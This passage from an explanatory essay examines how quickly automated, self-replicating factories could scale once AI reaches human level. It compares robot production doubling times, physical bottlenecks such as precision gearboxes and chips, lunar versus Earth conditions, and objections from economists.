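| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable. It starts from very few machines, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which do most of the useful factory work today, are growing the slowest.

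Wars show how production responds to sudden demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to robots gives doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for the mature types. A new industry can still take years to build. Even with wartime money, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

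Denain and Rivière then look for physical limits. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, with 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

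Most components are plentiful, but precision gearboxes are scarce. They turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million precision planetary gearboxes a year, and Denain and Rivière's example humanoid needs six, so present supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every gearbox went to them. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise gearbox output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since the parts need accuracy to a few micrometres but no clean rooms.

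If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. On their trend, production would be about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. Reaching 5 to 10 million would take about five doublings in three years, or one every six to eight months.

### Why "about a year" is weak agreement

Denain and Rivière's humanoids would double faster than Binder's whole economy, but the two results don't conflict, because a doubling time for robot production is not a replication time. Robot makers could grow quickly because they are small and can draw steel, motors, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy. Once they needed a large share of the world's motors, motor factories would have to double as well, and then the factories that supply them.

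The estimates also measure different things. The NASA team measured the mass of equipment, Davidson and Hadshar measured the value of capital, and Denain and Rivière counted the robots made each year. Binder measured physical output, using 2017 prices only to add different goods together.

The stock of robots, annual production and the value of that production can grow at different rates. If the world has ten million robots and raises production from one million a year to two million, production doubles, but the new robots add only a fifth to the stock. If the price of a robot halves at the same time, the value of a year's production doesn't change. These quantities all double together only when the mix of goods, the prices and the growth rate stay constant, which is unlikely in a boom.

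None of these works mentions the NASA study or Freitas and Merkle in its main text, so the modern figure did not come from the early studies. The early studies don't corroborate it either, because the NASA team chose one working year as a trial value, and their factory would have needed two calendar years to copy itself.

The two modern estimates of a year are not independent either. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting their first method. Binder thanks Davidson for comments and cites Davidson and Hadshar's earlier result as consistent with his own. Both estimates rely on comparing the value of capital with what it produces, so an error in that approach would affect both.

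The studies and the forecasts are more closely connected in the kind of system they describe. Freitas and Merkle distinguish a single machine that copies itself from a factory whose many specialised devices can copy one another. Davidson and Hadshar have the second kind in mind, as they doubt that individual robots will be able to replicate themselves and expect whole sets of factories to do it together. Binder's calculation applies the same idea to a national economy.

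### From the Moon to Earth

Earth is an easier place than the Moon to build factories, but it has some disadvantages for rapid growth:

| Difference on Earth | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Richer ores and plentiful water | Faster |
| Existing suppliers, roads and power stations | Faster, especially at the start |
| Fuel to burn at night | Faster |
| Industries that mostly serve consumers | Slower at the start |
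| People who consume part of the output | Slower |
| Permits, property and politics | Slower |

Earth's clearest advantage over the Moon is its ore. The lunar factory would have had to process 40 tons of soil for each ton of equipment, even though its designers left out copper. Copper ore on Earth averages about 0.5% metal by the figures in Binder's series, roughly 350 times the share in the soil of the Moon's dark plains. Binder puts mining at about 1% of American output, so even if metals became much harder to extract, growth would slow only slightly, though expensive oil and gas would slow it more.

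Suppliers help most early on. A robot factory on Earth can start with very low closure because it can order the bearings and chips that a lunar factory would have to make itself or wait for a rocket to deliver. But if the robot factories keep doubling, their suppliers have to grow too, just as shipments to the Moon would.

Consumption, by contrast, slows growth. Nobody would live in the lunar factory, so it could use all its output to make copies of itself. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, by Binder's figures, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder attributes this low reinvestment to the shortage of workers, since extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. If robots removed the shortage, people could reinvest far more, but only if they chose to consume a smaller share of what they produced.

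Because of these differences, no single correction can convert a lunar replication time into one for Earth. A factory on Earth would have better ore and could run at night, so it would probably replicate in less than the LMF's two calendar years if it put all its output into growth, but it might not if people consumed the usual share of that output.

The biggest difference is that Earth's industry has already achieved closure, with people as part of the system. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* takes this point to an extreme, calling the entire economy the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself. The lunar engineers had to find a small set of machines that could work without the rest of industry, while forecasters on Earth can assume all of industry is available and ask what would replace the workers.

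### What AI would supply, and what it wouldn't

Capable AI would mainly supply information closure, the ability to direct and control every step. This would fill many of the gaps that the NASA team admitted, such as the lack of robots that could recognise a damaged part, inspect a circuit or dig without an operator.

These gaps still hold back ordinary factories. One engineer, replying to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an employer that had tried for more than a decade to automate production fully. Its machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but it still needed people because no available robot could do a machinist's odd jobs, such as changing cutting inserts and clearing away tangles of metal shavings. A robot that could do these jobs would change how fast the factory could grow, even if it made no new kinds of parts.

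But AI would not supply the parts themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath's three tests for closure help identify the difficulty. Existing industry passes the qualitative test because it can make precision gearboxes, but it currently fails the quantitative test because it makes enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Whether it passes the throughput test depends on how fast people or robots can build more gearbox plants.

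Input-output tables can hide this kind of failure, because an industry's output may be large enough in dollars and still include too little of one essential component. For example, a robot that needs 40 gearboxes is of little use if only 39 are available.

Chips are a harder case because AI runs on them. A workforce of intelligent robots needs more computing power each time it doubles, so AI increases the need for chip plants even as it reduces the need for people.

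Binder's series assumes that a server with eight AI chips, costing $275,000, can do as much computing as about 30 human brains. Ten million robots working continuously would then need about 330,000 servers. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing power, they would need 33 million servers.

In the comments on Binder's first post, one reader argued that making the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling every year, because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that investors could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry more. He conceded that he had not investigated in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that older types of chip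 would be much easier to scale up than those that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits.

Some delays would remain no matter how clever the AI was. Binder's later post lists concrete that has to set, furnace linings that have to cure, and chip plants that need time to raise the share of working chips.

### From human-level AI to automated manufacturing

The lag between human-level AI and largely automated manufacturing is the remaining development time plus the bootstrapping time, which covers set-up and all the doublings.

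If automated factories start with 1% of their target capacity, they need log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings to reach it. That takes about seven years if each doubling takes one year, and about 13 if each takes two.

The lag also includes time for development and set-up. If engineers need another year to make production lines work without people, the first factories take nine months to build, and each doubling takes a year, the total is a little over eight years. If development takes five years, construction two years and each doubling two years, the total is about 20 years. These development times are only examples. The NASA team planned on 20 years of development, but engineers now have far better robots, and any development they finish before human-level AI arrives doesn't add to the lag.

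The starting capacity also has to be built. If the target is a billion humanoids, a starting capacity of 1% is ten million, which is a full year's production at the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the end of 2030.

Help from existing industry could shorten the lag considerably, though a lunar factory could get it only by rocket. If ordinary factories add automated capacity equal to 5% of the target every year while the automated factories copy themselves, growing from 1% to 100% of the target takes 3.7 years instead of 6.6 with annual doublings, and 5.8 years instead of 13.3 with doublings every two years. The help matters most when self-replication is slow.

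Technical progress would shorten the growth period too. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as experience makes robots cheaper to build. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting from one year per doubling, the growth period would fall from 6.6 years to about 4.7.

### What sceptics and optimists reply

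Many economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which he accepts may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that growth would rise dramatically in a wide range of models if production were fully automated, so that machines could replicate themselves. The dispute is therefore largely about whether and when machines will be able to do every necessary job.

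A few tasks that are hard to automate could limit growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The argument works if displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs quickly and live near them, but those jobs might take years of training.

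Another objection, raised by a reader of Binder's series, is that people may not want twice as much every year. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Another reader suggested that beyond that, arms races or grand ideological projects could absorb any amount of production. The first reader replied that these are special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy.

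Politics may be the largest uncertainty. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder does argue that bans would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. But approving a power line can take years even when a government favours growth. Decades earlier, Freitas similarly wrote that people may never build a self-replicating factory, even if they have the technology, unless the design is economically, politically and socially feasible.
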